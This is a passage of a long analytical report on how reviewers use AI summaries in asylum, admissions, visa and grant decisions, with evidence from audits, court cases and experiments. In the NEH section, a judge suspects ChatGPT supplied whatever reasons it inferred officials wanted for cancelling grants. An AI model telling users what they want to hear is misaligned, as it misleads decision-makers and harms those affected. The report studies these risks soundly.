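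There is some evidence that caseworkers went back to the source. A few interviewees said the tool saved them little time because it gave no references, which suggests they were looking for the passages behind its statements. In a 2025 survey by the borders inspectorate, 73% of caseworkers said they always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the person who interviews the claimant also makes the decision. When they work this way, the summary reminds them of an interview they conducted themselves.

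The risk is greater when a caseworker takes over a case after someone else has done the interview. The new caseworker has only the transcript and the summary, and would not already know that the claimant had hesitated over a date or mentioned a second arrest. The original interviewer could also forget such details during a long wait between interview and decision.

Some caseworkers probably read more efficiently and others read less, but the published average doesn't show how many did each. The individual times in the pilot logs would help, because a cluster of very short times would suggest that some caseworkers skipped reading. The Home Office refused a request for information about the evaluation. ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), a decision by the UK's information regulator, upheld the refusal on the grounds that the material concerned policy formulation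 and that the department had received information in confidence.

Sources also disagree about what counts as checking. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a critical briefing for politicians, write that caseworkers do not have to verify the AI's output against the source. This is compatible with the duty to read the transcript that Norris describes, because caseworkers can read it without comparing the summary with it. A caseworker could read the transcript, write the decision from the summary days later and repeat an error that a comparison would have revealed.

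### From pilot to every caseworker

The Home Office made APS available to all asylum caseworkers in July 2025. ACS became operational on 27 April 2026, although Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) gives January 2026 as the intended date.

A week before that, an MP asked about the error rates of the AI tools, and Norris cited the pilot's figure of 9%. Another MP asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. Norris replied on 28 April that the tool could not decide a claim, that caseworkers had to read the evidence, and that regular quality checks covered interviews and decisions. He said that arrangements for evaluating ACS in use were still "being set out".

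None of these measures stops a faulty summary from reaching a caseworker. The quality checks cover whether the caseworker has considered all the documents submitted in support of a claim, but the assessor has to judge this mainly from the finished decision. If both the summary and the decision leave out a second arrest, the assessor will find the omission only by going back to the transcript.

### The 203 checks

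Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from live use. An investigation by Open Rights Group, a UK digital rights organisation that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, made the results public. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, 22% failed an initial assessment, and 30 of the 56 examined at a second stage also failed.

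These figures are confusing because 22% of 203 is about 45 summaries, but 56 went to the second stage. At least 11 of those must have passed the first stage or received no clear result. The overall failure rate depends on how the stages fit together:

- If the second stage was a closer look at doubtful summaries and its verdict was final, 30 of 203 failed, or 15%. Open Rights Group gives this percentage.
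- If either stage could fail a summary and every second-stage failure had already failed the first, the total is about 45, or 22%.
- If the second stage found 30 failures that the first had missed, about 75 failed, or 37%.

Open Rights Group notes that the procedure for failing a summary was unclear. Even so, the lowest of the three rates is well above the pilot's 9%. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the 22% figure has a margin of sampling error of about six percentage points either way.

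The pilot figure is no longer a reliable estimate of how often the tool fails, though ministers were using it as one only a week before the rollout. The tool did not necessarily get worse. The later specialists may have been stricter or picked cases that looked difficult, and the tool was now summarising interviews from every unit instead of two.

The 22% depends most on whether the later specialists failed summaries for leaving out key facts, the faults that caseworkers are least likely to notice. Missing information was a reason to remove a summary in the pilot, but the reported totals do not separate omissions from false statements. If the specialists failed summaries only for false statements, the true share of unsafe summaries could be higher.

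In the pilot, about 90 of every 1,000 summaries were faulty, and specialists removed them all. At the first-stage failure rate, about 220 faulty summaries in every 1,000 now reach a caseworker. If caseworkers read every transcript, they have a chance to correct each faulty summary. If they left 32% of transcripts unread, as in the most pessimistic account of the time saving, about 70 of the faulty summaries would be used in decisions by caseworkers who had not read the transcript. This assumes that caseworkers are equally likely to skip the transcript whether the summary is faulty or accurate.

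Open Rights Group also points out that the 203 summaries checked are only 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases processed over the period. That estimate looks high for completed decisions, because the whole queue had fallen below 50,000 the previous November, although new claims kept arriving. It may count every summary the tool generated. With 20,000 cases, the share would be 1%. In either case, 203 well-chosen summaries can give a fair estimate of the error rate, but checking them does not protect claimants whose summaries nobody checked.

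### What the borders inspector found

Whether a caseworker reads a transcript also depends on the time available. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) was published in June by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. The inspection ran from June to December 2025, before the ACS rollout, so it covered the conditions into which the tool was introduced, not the tool itself.

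Of the 252 caseworkers who answered the inspectorate's survey, 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output, 2% said quality, and 11% said both. Most (86%) said their targets were not at the right level, and half said they did not regularly meet them. Managers raised the productivity targets in July 2025, when no core unit was meeting its quality target.

Under such targets, the 23-minute saving could easily become compulsory. If managers expect a caseworker to finish a transcript in 49 minutes because the average user does, anyone who needs 72 minutes to read it properly will fall behind. There is no evidence that managers have built the saving into their targets, but a caseworker who already misses targets has a strong reason to read less, whatever the official instructions require.

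Staff turnover makes this worse. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 caseworkers left, typically after about 11 months in the job, an annual rate of 42%. In the survey, 44% said they had received no mentoring. Many caseworkers will therefore have learned the job recently and with little help. New recruits will use AI summaries from the start, so they will have no earlier way of working to compare them with.

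The standard of decisions was already low before ACS. In the year to October 2025, inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, against a target of 75%. The Home Office calculated 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two figures. Home Office staff separately reviewed 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 contained too little evidence to support a decision.

So a faulty decision after April 2026 was not necessarily caused by the tool, and the summaries might even help an inexperienced caseworker notice a central fact. But these problems with the quality data make it harder to use the same system to show that AI does no harm. Senior caseworkers reviewed how technical specialists in the units had assessed decisions, and found only 38% of those assessments satisfactory.

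In the survey, only six caseworkers said they had used ACS, compared with 95 who had used APS and 38 who had used other AI tools. Inspectors found that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, although managers said they had dealt with these instances. Suspending ACS might therefore lead some caseworkers to use tools that the department has not approved and cannot check.

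### The case for suspending the tools

The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published on 12 October 2026, calls for such a suspension, an independent audit and an inspection. The title is slightly imprecise, since the tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o model through Microsoft's cloud service, not the public chatbot.

The Home Office's own statements strongly support some of the group's criticisms. The group complains that claimants are not told that AI has summarised their interview, and Norris confirmed in April that the department gives them no details of its processes or tools. This removes a useful check, because the claimant is the one person who would immediately notice that the summary had left out an arrest or confused two brothers, and has good reason to report it.

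The group also goes too far in saying that there is "no quality assurance" for ACS summaries, since its own figures come from checks by Home Office specialists. It would be fairer to say that nobody checks most summaries before a caseworker uses them. The complaint is stronger for APS. Norris told Parliament in April that expert testing of the tool was continuing, but by August Anna Turley, who had taken over the correspondence, had confirmed that it had stopped.

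Open Rights Group's *How AI in asylum decision-making drives failure and cost* makes a different argument, that officers write summaries partly to put their own thoughts in order. If so, even an accurate AI summary could do some harm, because the caseworker would no longer do the thinking involved in writing one. This fits with Melumad and Yun's experiments on learning from a ready-made synthesis, though their participants were not deciding anything comparable to an asylum claim.

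The group also doubts the promised efficiency. It calculates that average monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision had grown by 29%. The queue had shrunk and many staff had left, so these figures are not evidence that ACS slowed anyone down, but they do show that saving time on one task need not produce more decisions overall. The longer wait also means that caseworkers remember less of the interview when they decide, which gives the summary more influence.

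The Home Office's main reply is that people make the decisions. In June, Norris said that AI helps to analyse data and inform choices but does not decide asylum applications. This reply does not address the concern that a person may refuse asylum after reading an incomplete account.

Open Rights Group returned to the subject on 27 October in *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a wider survey of AI in the immigration system. The Home Office responded that it regularly evaluates the tools and plans to publish updated results, according to *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* (UA.News), which relays an article in The Guardian. No independent inspection of the tools had taken place by mid-October. *AI is creating a 'digital hostile environment', report warns* (Elton, 2026) covered the complaint in November that the public does not know how the department uses AI.

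## What have admissions, visa and grant decisions shown?

US officials cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants in 2025. One of the two men who chose which grants to cut testified that neither of them had read any of the applications. The evidence in the other cases is much weaker. Universities, a software company and Canada's immigration department all say that reviewers still consult the full file, but they give no figures on how often.

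The cases in this section are real selection decisions, unlike most of the experiments. But only Syracuse University's plan involves an AI summary in the strict sense. Elsewhere, reviewers saw extracted grades, a row in a spreadsheet or a one-line AI verdict. As with a summary, they could stop there or open the file. At Virginia Tech, by contrast, the AI gives a score and a person still has to read the essay.

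### Syracuse's plan

Syracuse announced in November 2026 that AI would "conduct the first review" of applicants' transcripts. According to Higher Ed Dive, the AI will convert grades to a uniform scale, gather information about the high school and draft a short summary to attach to the application. Admissions readers can then ask the AI questions about the file. The university says its staff will still review every application and make every decision, and that the later stages will "remain entirely human".

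"Review" could mean reading every essay and letter, or reading the summary and opening whatever looks interesting. Syracuse tested the system on old applications with the personal information removed, which can show whether the grades are right but not how a busy reader uses the summary. The university expects faster decisions and more time for counsellors to work with applicants. Some of that time may come from no longer converting grades by hand, rather than from reading less of each application.

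The question feature could lead readers to open the file or take the place of reading it. A reader who asks whether any letter explains an applicant's weak autumn term might learn about a father's illness that the summary left out. But the reader has to suspect there is something to explain before asking, and the answer is another short text written by AI, so someone could ask ten questions about an applicant without opening a document.

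Other universities have been more cautious. The University of Pennsylvania says that it limits AI to "administrative rather than evaluative" work and that staff check the results before they affect a student's file. Officials from Michigan, Rice and the University of Georgia said at a conference that their universities do not use AI to review applications.

### Wrong grades in Cortex

Medical residency programmes already use software for one of the jobs Syracuse wants to give AI. Cortex, made by Thalamus, extracts grades from medical school transcripts and displays them with percentiles and graphs, so that programmes can compare applicants from schools with different grading scales. The AAMC, the association of US medical colleges, arranged for every programme using its application service to have Cortex free from July 2025.

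That autumn, some of the grades on screen were wrong. In *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025), Thalamus says the text-recognition software misread poor or crooked scans, and denies that an AI had invented anything. The company says that 10 of more than 4,000 customer inquiries reported inaccuracies, and that it promptly corrected every wrong grade.

Thalamus did not say how many applicants' records were affected. The figure of ten counts only reports, and dividing it by the 4,000 inquiries would not give a useful error rate because customers could have been asking about anything. The company says Cortex is now more than 99.3% accurate, based on a comparison with about 20,000 grades. If 0.7% of grades were wrong and each applicant had seven grades, about 5% of applicants would have at least one wrong grade. The true share could be lower because a bad scan probably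 causes several errors on the same transcript.

Thalamus found some errors through its own checks and learned of others from users. In *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025), the company says that programme directors used the official record to identify the correct grade in every case it investigated. This is weak evidence of how often directors checked the transcript, because a director who believed the grade on screen would have had nothing to report. Thalamus could have found the same perfect record even if hardly any directors opened the transcript.

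Reviewers could easily open the transcript, because Cortex had "View Transcript" links on the applicant's summary page, along with a reminder to verify the grades. Thalamus says that six years of user research show programmes relying on the full application, though it gives no numbers. Some reviewers presumably did consult the originals, since the company mentions programmes that expected the percentiles to match those in the medical school's written evaluation of the student.

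Thalamus had advertised "analysis of grades without manual review" of the transcript or the school's evaluation as a key feature, but in 2025 it told programmes to verify grades against those documents. A programme that did so would save little time on reading grades, although the percentiles could still be useful.

The harm was probably limited, because programmes could not filter, sort or automatically reject applicants by the extracted grades, and only about 10% had used Cortex to evaluate and select applicants by mid-October. Thalamus chose not to email all applicants because it did not want to cause panic, and later apologised to those who would have liked to know. It also promised a portal where applicants could check their grades from the 2027 season. This is sensible because applicants know their own grades and have good reason to report a mistake.

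### Virginia Tech's second score

Applicants to Virginia Tech write four short essays. Two people scored each essay until autumn 2025, when an AI model replaced one of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews*. If the model's score differs from the person's by more than two points on a 12-point scale, a second person reads the essay.

The AI does not give readers a shorter version of the essay, so it offers no obvious way to avoid reading the original. If readers enter their score before they see the AI's, they also have to form their own view. This protects against automation bias better than putting a summary in front of the file would.

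But the university has deliberately cut the amount of human reading. It received 57,622 applications the previous year, and its readers average two minutes per essay, so a complete second reading would take about 7,700 hours. Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment management, estimates the saving at "at least 8,000 hours". His estimate appears to allow no extra reading time for essays on which the person and the AI disagree.

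The remaining reader could still read very little without being noticed. Someone who gave every essay a 7 would trigger a second human reading only when the AI's score was below 5 or above 9. When two people scored each essay, a careless reader at least had a colleague who had read it.

Virginia Tech (2025) says it spent three years researching the tool with its own scientists, and that the tool will help it keep pace with applications while increasing fairness. Espinoza adds that AI "doesn't get grumpy". That is a fair point, but if the model consistently misjudges a certain kind of writer, the second reader steps in only when the human score differs enough from the model's.

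A university can handle a large number of applications without doing this. UCLA had more than 145,000 first-year applicants and still has two people evaluate each one. It has over 300 readers, compared with Virginia Tech's 200, although UCLA may pay its readers for many more hours. The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill took a smaller step than Virginia Tech, using AI to provide "data points" about essays and transcripts, but applicants and parents still criticised it strongly. The university responded that trained human evaluators assess every application comprehensively.

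### Canada's spreadsheet

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, built a tool called Chinook in Microsoft Excel for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. It takes information from the department's main case system and shows it in a more convenient layout. According to a department affidavit that Meurrens describes in *Chinook*, officers can see several applications on one spreadsheet and complete administrative steps in batches. The Logic reports that the tool also helps draft refusal letters.

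The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Chinook* claims that the Chinook tool reduces documents of hundreds of pages to a few lines. IRCC says instead that it displays fields already in the case system, uses no AI and makes no recommendation. Under either description, an officer who reads only the spreadsheet has not read the applicant's study plan.

According to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, officers still review what applicants submit, and Chinook does not make their review less thorough. The briefing does not report how often officers open the documents or how long they spend on them.

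According to the same briefing, Chinook increased efficiency by 18% to 30% in a sample of overseas offices in December 2020. IRCC attributes this to fewer delays from slow systems and to "shorter review time per application". Officers may only have stopped waiting for screens to load, or they may have stopped opening some documents. The average doesn't show which happened, and the same is true of the 23 minutes that Home Office caseworkers saved.

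Chinook can also direct an officer's attention. Experienced officers enter keywords that flag applications with a suspected risk or a reason for urgency, such as a wedding. A flag might prompt an officer to read a document they would otherwise have skipped, or make them suspicious before they start reading. The department keeps no overall statistics on the flags and withholds the risk keywords to prevent fraud.

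### What the Federal Court looked at

Applicants have argued in Canada's Federal Court that Chinook made their refusals unfair. In *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, Toronto immigration lawyers Karas and Asadi (2026) review the main rulings and find that the court has neither prohibited the tool nor treated its use as a defence.

In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit argued that the decision had been made with AI through Chinook. The court found that an officer had made the decision, and held that the use of AI does not determine whether a decision is reasonable. IRCC takes the case to mean that an officer's use of Chinook is "irrelevant". Karas and Asadi read it more narrowly, as a rejection of general complaints about the tool. An applicant has to connect the tool to a specific error, and the applicant in *Raja* (2023)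 lost because he had no evidence of one.

Applicants have done better when the officer's reasons did not fit the file:

- In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes on a study permit were mostly stock phrases that appeared to come from Chinook. The court accepts stock phrases in principle, but these reasons were illogical and it set the refusal aside.
- In *Khosravi* (2023), the applicant had explained her study plan and change of career in detail, and the officer's reasons did not properly respond. The judge did not find that Chinook had caused this, but warned that a decision may be unreasonable if the tool gives an officer a truncated view of the application.
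- In *Mehrara* (2024), the officer doubted the logic of a study plan without dealing with the evidence for it. The court again set the refusal aside without blaming Chinook.

These rulings suggest, but do not establish, that the officers skipped the documents. The court compared the reasons with the evidence, and an officer who read everything but pasted in a stock paragraph would also fail that comparison. An officer could also pass it without reading anything, by writing a plausible paragraph about an ordinary application. The cases come only from refused applicants who went to court, so they can't show how common the problem is.

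Proving that Chinook affected a decision is harder still because some of the material it generates is deleted. The judge in *Mehrara* did not need that material to decide the case, but cautioned that deleting it systematically may not be best practice, particularly where there are risk flags. An earlier test case about a student from Ghana, *Ocran*, was supposed to settle whether the official record is complete when officers use Chinook. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2022) says the court dismissed the student's challenge without ruling on that question.

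### A yes-or-no question about 1,162 grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a US agency that funds scholars, museums and libraries. In spring 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body created by President Trump, set out to cancel NEH grants awarded under President Biden. The best account of how DOGE chose the grants is *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), written by the federal judge who heard the resulting lawsuits.

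NEH staff had already rated the grants in a spreadsheet by how far they involved diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects the president wanted to stop funding. Two DOGE officials, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then went through the spreadsheet. Cavanaugh testified that they looked at the short project description, the size of the grant and the money left to pay, but did not review the applications. They did not look at project websites either. Cavanaugh considered the descriptions thorough.

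Fox gave ChatGPT the descriptions of grants that NEH staff had marked as not applicable. He wrote, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. The answers fill 1,162 rows of a spreadsheet.

One project examined how the plastics industry had persuaded American cities to change their building codes. ChatGPT answered yes for this project, explained that the industry had influenced municipal officials, and added the tag "#DEI". It also answered yes for a plan to digitise books with movable flaps, saying this would promote "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

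These answers were visibly poor even without the full application. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, received them in the final list without being told that ChatGPT had written them. He still noticed that some contained no reason to cancel the grant, and asked DOGE to spare those projects. Fox and Cavanaugh refused. The cancellation lists included about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 Biden-era grants survived.

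This makes the case a poor example of automation complacency, because the two officials were not misled by a tool they had come to trust. Fox testified that he was looking for additional grants to terminate, and McDonald said the aim was a "clean slate". Even if they had read the applications, they might have spared very few grants. McMahon suspects that ChatGPT supplied whatever reasons it inferred the officials wanted. Nobody tested this, and a question about whether a project relates "at all" to such a broad subject is likely to get a yes whatever the officials wanted.

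The agency's usual procedure also relied on summaries of a kind. Expert panels assessed each proposal, staff and an advisory council made recommendations, and the chair accepted the council's advice more than 90% of the time. The chair may have read few proposals closely, but could rely on people who had. When DOGE cancelled the grants, its officials relied on a description of each grant and sometimes on a sentence about that description. They also dismissed the objections of the person who knew the agency best.

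The government argued that it was lawfully carrying out the president's orders and that McDonald had made the final decision. In May 2026 McMahon ruled against it on both points. She held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"* reports that she also barred the administration from enforcing the cancellations. Veltman (2026) reports in *NEH announces $41M in new grants* that in July it was still unclear when the grantees would receive their money.

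The plaintiffs argued that cancelling grants without considering them individually was arbitrary, but McMahon declined to take jurisdiction over that claim. The ruling therefore does not establish that officials must read an application before cancelling a grant.

### Did it help to have the source one click away?

| Case | What reviewers see or saw | Where the full source was | What is known about reading |
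|---|---|---|---|
| Syracuse | AI summary and answers to questions | In the application, with the summary attached | The university says staff will review every application |
| Virginia Tech | The essay | In front of the reader | One person reads each essay instead of two, unless the scores differ widely |
| Cortex | Extracted grades and percentiles | Linked from the same page | Some reviewers opened the transcript; Thalamus gives no share |
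| Chinook | Fields from several applications | Outside the spreadsheet | IRCC says officers review what applicants submit |
| NEH grants | Project description, with a ChatGPT answer for some | In the agency's files | DOGE officials opened no applications |

Only Cortex clearly put a link to the source beside the extracted information. The link made a documented difference in the handful of cases where someone noticed a wrong grade and checked it. There is no comparison with programmes that lacked the link, so we don't know how many more reviewers opened a transcript because of it.

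A reviewer's motive for checking the file may matter more than how easy the file is to reach. A residency director who trusts a wrong grade may turn down a good doctor or have to train a weak one, so the director has some reason to check. Fox and Cavanaugh could presumably have asked the NEH for any application they wanted, but they had no stake in whether a book about plastics was good. Giving them a link to the application would therefore probably have changed nothing.

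The NEH case is also the only one in which outsiders learned what the decision-makers had read, and they learned it through a lawsuit. The government's first set of records contained 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. The court ordered a fuller search, which produced about 3,700 more, and the plaintiffs questioned the officials under oath. Thalamus could much more easily find out what its reviewers had read, by counting how many of those who saw a wrong grade clicked "View Transcript".

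## Which workflows and summary designs keep reviewers reading the file?

The two most promising practices seem to be having reviewers read the file and record a view before they see the summary, and showing the summary beside the file with a link from each statement to its source passage. The evidence comes from radiologists, patients, shoppers and members of the public, not from people choosing among applicants. Most of the experiments measured how good people's judgements were, not how much they read.

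Both practices have drawbacks. In particular, a summary saves little time if the reviewer must read the whole file before seeing it.

### Judging before the summary appears

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first information one receives. A reviewer who starts with the summary of Dana, the invented food bank applicant, reads that she is "blunt" and may then read her manager's letter with that in mind. If the reviewer reads the letter and writes down a score first, they already have an opinion to weigh the summary against.

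*First Impressions*, an experiment by Wang and colleagues, shows how much it can matter whether people read an AI summary before or after the source text. The researchers asked 278 people in the United States to rate four products, including a camera and a dog leash, as possible purchases for a friend. They independently varied whether the summary came before or after four customer reviews, and whether each of the two texts was positive or negative. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after the description, after the first text and after the second, so the researchers could measure how much each text changed the rating.

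The estimates imply that a summary moved people's opinion of a product in the summary's direction by about 0.9 points when it came before the reviews and about 0.4 points when it came after. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Negative summaries had the largest effect, lowering opinions by about 1.5 points when they came first, while positive ones in that position raised them by only 0.3. The researchers had rewritten the summaries by hand to be wholly positive or wholly negative, so a typical AI summary would probably move people less.

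When the summary and the reviews disagreed, participants' judgements moved further towards the reviews. So a reviewer who reads an unfair summary and then the file may well correct for it. But Wang and colleagues showed every participant both texts, whereas a busy reviewer can stop after the summary.

Participants were also poor judges of what had influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it had influenced them more in about 28%. Reviewers who say they only glanced at the summary may therefore be sincerely mistaken about its effect.

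The best evidence from professionals comes from veterinary medicine. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's opinion along with the image, and the other eight saw it only after recording a provisional diagnosis.

When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its opinion from the start agreed with it in 71% of cases, while those who judged first agreed in 65%. The difference came almost entirely from findings that were not critical to the animal's health (76% and 65%). On critical findings the two groups barely differed (67% and 65%), perhaps because the radiologists examined those closely whatever the AI's opinion was.

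The radiologists who judged before seeing the AI's diagnosis rarely changed their minds afterwards. They revised 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses, which was about 5% of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. They avoided some of its mistakes this way but didn't learn much from it, although it was right more often than either group of radiologists. An admissions reader who scores a file first and overlooks an award on page 30 could be just as reluctant to raise the score after seeing the award in the summary.

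Judging first did not take the radiologists longer. Both groups averaged a little over three minutes per image. But everyone had to look at the X-ray anyway, and it fit on one screen, so we can infer little from their times about reviewers who could read a summary instead of a 50-page transcript.

### What happens to the first judgement?

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) found a much larger effect, but it mostly disappeared once people saw the AI's opinion. The study gave 150 Spanish members of the public three criminal cases, each with seven witness statements, and asked how likely the defendant was to be guilty. Half the participants gave their judgement and then saw an assessment that supposedly came from an AI. The others saw the assessment first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The assessment was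 right in the first two cases and wrong in the third.

In the third case, 66.2% of people who had not yet seen the AI's assessment judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. Both groups had gone through the witness statements before any assessment appeared. Seeing the evidence first therefore did not protect people who had not yet committed to a view.

The people who judged first then saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change it. Only 43.2% of them then gave the right answer, compared with 34.2% of the other group given the same choice, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.256). Few people in either group accepted the AI's answer outright. The published totals imply that 67 of the 150 chose "medium" probability of guilt, which was also wrong.

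When the AI was right, 63.2% of the people who had seen its assessments judged both cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not yet seen them. This shows that the AI's help was useful, but it is not really an argument against judging first, because the second group had yet to receive that help.

The effect was in the same direction in a second experiment with 260 people and nine cases. When the witnesses suggested innocence and the AI wrongly suggested guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's view put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for people who had already seen it.

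An organisation that uses this method should therefore keep the first judgement on record instead of letting the reviewer overwrite it. If a reviewer gives Dana 8 out of 10 after reading her letters and 5 after reading the summary, a colleague can ask what changed. Agudo and colleagues did not test this rule, but their results suggest that the first judgement can be better.

The method fails if reviewers record a judgement without reading the file. Asking them to cite a particular passage in their reasons makes this harder, although a reviewer could still take one from the first page without reading the rest.

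### The cost of reading first

If Home Office caseworkers had to finish reading the transcript before the summary appeared, they would lose whatever part of their 23-minute saving came from reading less.

Lahlou, Gouttebroze and colleagues (2026), in *Writing literature reviews with AI*, found a similar problem when they compared six versions of a literature review drawn from a pool of 280 papers. The AI's drafts looked well informed at first glance, but finding the gaps took knowledge of the field. People get that knowledge by reading the papers, which is the work the AI was supposed to reduce. The researchers concluded that AI saved less time than one would expect. Although their study did not involve choosing among people, a reviewer looking for omissions in a summary faces the same difficulty.

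One compromise is for reviewers to read part of the file before the summary. A reviewer could read the personal statement and letters, record a score, and then use the summary as a guide to the transcript and remaining essays. The reviewer would still read the documents in which tone matters most, but could miss a fact that appears only in the rest of the file.

### Delays, buttons and a first guess

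Recording a judgement first is one kind of cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think or commit to a view before they rely on an AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three kinds. One group of participants had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Another had to click a button to see the suggestion, and a third had to wait 30 seconds for it.

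The 199 participants, recruited online, looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

| When the AI was wrong | Suggestion shown at once | With a forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the ingredient the AI wrongly suggested | 64% | 48% | n/a |
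| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Got the whole substitution right | 3% | 9% | 18% |

The forcing steps reduced overreliance but left people much worse at spotting the ingredient than those who had no AI to mislead them. For the full substitution, people followed the AI's wrong advice in 26% of cases with a forcing step and 30% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all the questions, including those the AI got right, the forcing steps made no difference to performance. The three kinds of step did about equally well, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer a first guess to a delay.

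Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones, at 2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale. Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of completely correct answers from 2% to 11% among people who scored high on this trait. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. But it was also the high scorers who liked and trusted the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones.

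A manager who goes by staff feedback could therefore drop the step because of complaints from the people it helps most. The reviewers most likely to rely on the summary without thinking might not object to the step and might benefit little from it.

Delays add little to a reviewer's workload, since 30 seconds on each of 400 files comes to three hours and 20 minutes. But 30 seconds is enough time to study a picture of a meal, not to read an application. A delay would at most give reviewers a chance to start reading, and only if the file is already open. After a few dozen files, they might well use the time to check their email. Clicking a button could become just as automatic.

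### Links from the summary to the file

A provenance link is meant to make checking easier by connecting a statement in the summary to the passage it came from. In *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024), the summary and the source appear side by side, and hovering over a phrase in the summary highlights the matching passage in the source.

The researchers tested this with 21 people, mostly members of a patient and family advisory council, who answered questions about doctors' notes. For half the questions, phrases in the summary had links. Some summaries contained real errors by the language model GPT-4. The researchers designed the questions about those summaries so that readers had to notice that the summary and the note disagreed.

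On those questions, participants gave the right answer 70% of the time with links and 12.5% without them. They were also faster with links, averaging 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. When experts had already corrected the summary, participants got 90% right with links and 75% without, a difference that could be due to chance. They felt no more confident with the links, even though they did much better on the faulty summaries.

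This is the largest benefit in any of the experiments on summary design, and it concerns actual summaries. But the setting was favourable, because the notes were about 300 words long and a researcher was on the video call. Each participant also had to answer a question that hinted at a mistake, which an admissions reader with 80 files doesn't get.

Links also help reviewers catch some faults more than others. In Dana's summary, a link from "14 paid staff" would lead to her statement, which gives the number as 4. A link from "describes her as blunt" would lead to the manager's letter, where a reviewer who read the next sentence would see that she took the criticism well. But the summary never mentions that Dana speaks Polish, so there is no phrase to link.

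*Traceable Text* does include a feature that might help reviewers notice omissions. Readers can hold down a key to highlight every passage in the source that the summary covers, leaving the rest unmarked. A reviewer who did this with the manager's letter would see that the sentence about Polish was not highlighted. The experiment did not measure whether people caught omissions this way. Most of a long file would be unmarked, so the feature would be more useful for a one-page letter than for a 50-page transcript.

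Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that links from a summary to its source could discourage people from reading the source in full. Three of their participants worked through every link. A reviewer who did the same with an application would feel thorough but would have read only the passages the model had selected.

The links can be wrong. Medical experts checked 159 of them and found 129 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. Checking each short note and its summary took the experts 10 to 25 minutes. At that rate, verifying the summaries of 400 applications would take 67 to 167 hours, even if each application were only 300 words long. Reading the applications would be quicker, so in practice reviewers will get links that nobody has verified.

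*PaperTrail* (2026) reports a later, less encouraging test of a system that matches individual claims in an AI answer with claims and evidence in scientific papers. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the AI's text less than they did with ordinary citations, but edited it in much the same way. The paper attributes the unchanged editing to time pressure, a slow system and a complicated interface. Reviewers with a queue of files are already short of time, and a badly built tool could add the other two problems.

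People may be more likely to open documents that are on the screen where they work. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), participants had the evidence on the same screen as the task. About two thirds of them opened every document, and almost all opened at least one for each claim. In earlier studies that linked to outside websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. The tasks differed, so the location of the evidence may explain only part of the gap. Reviewers may also open fewer documents than these participants, whose task was to check claims, because a reviewer may already regard the summary as an answer.

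### Citations that reassure without anyone opening them

Links can also backfire. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot questions and rate how much they trusted its answers. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got random citations, taken from other people's questions.

People trusted answers with citations more, and the researchers report that this held even when the citations were random. One citation raised trust about as much as five. Participants checked citations, by moving the mouse over a number to see the web address, in only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.77%). When they checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than an answer without citations.

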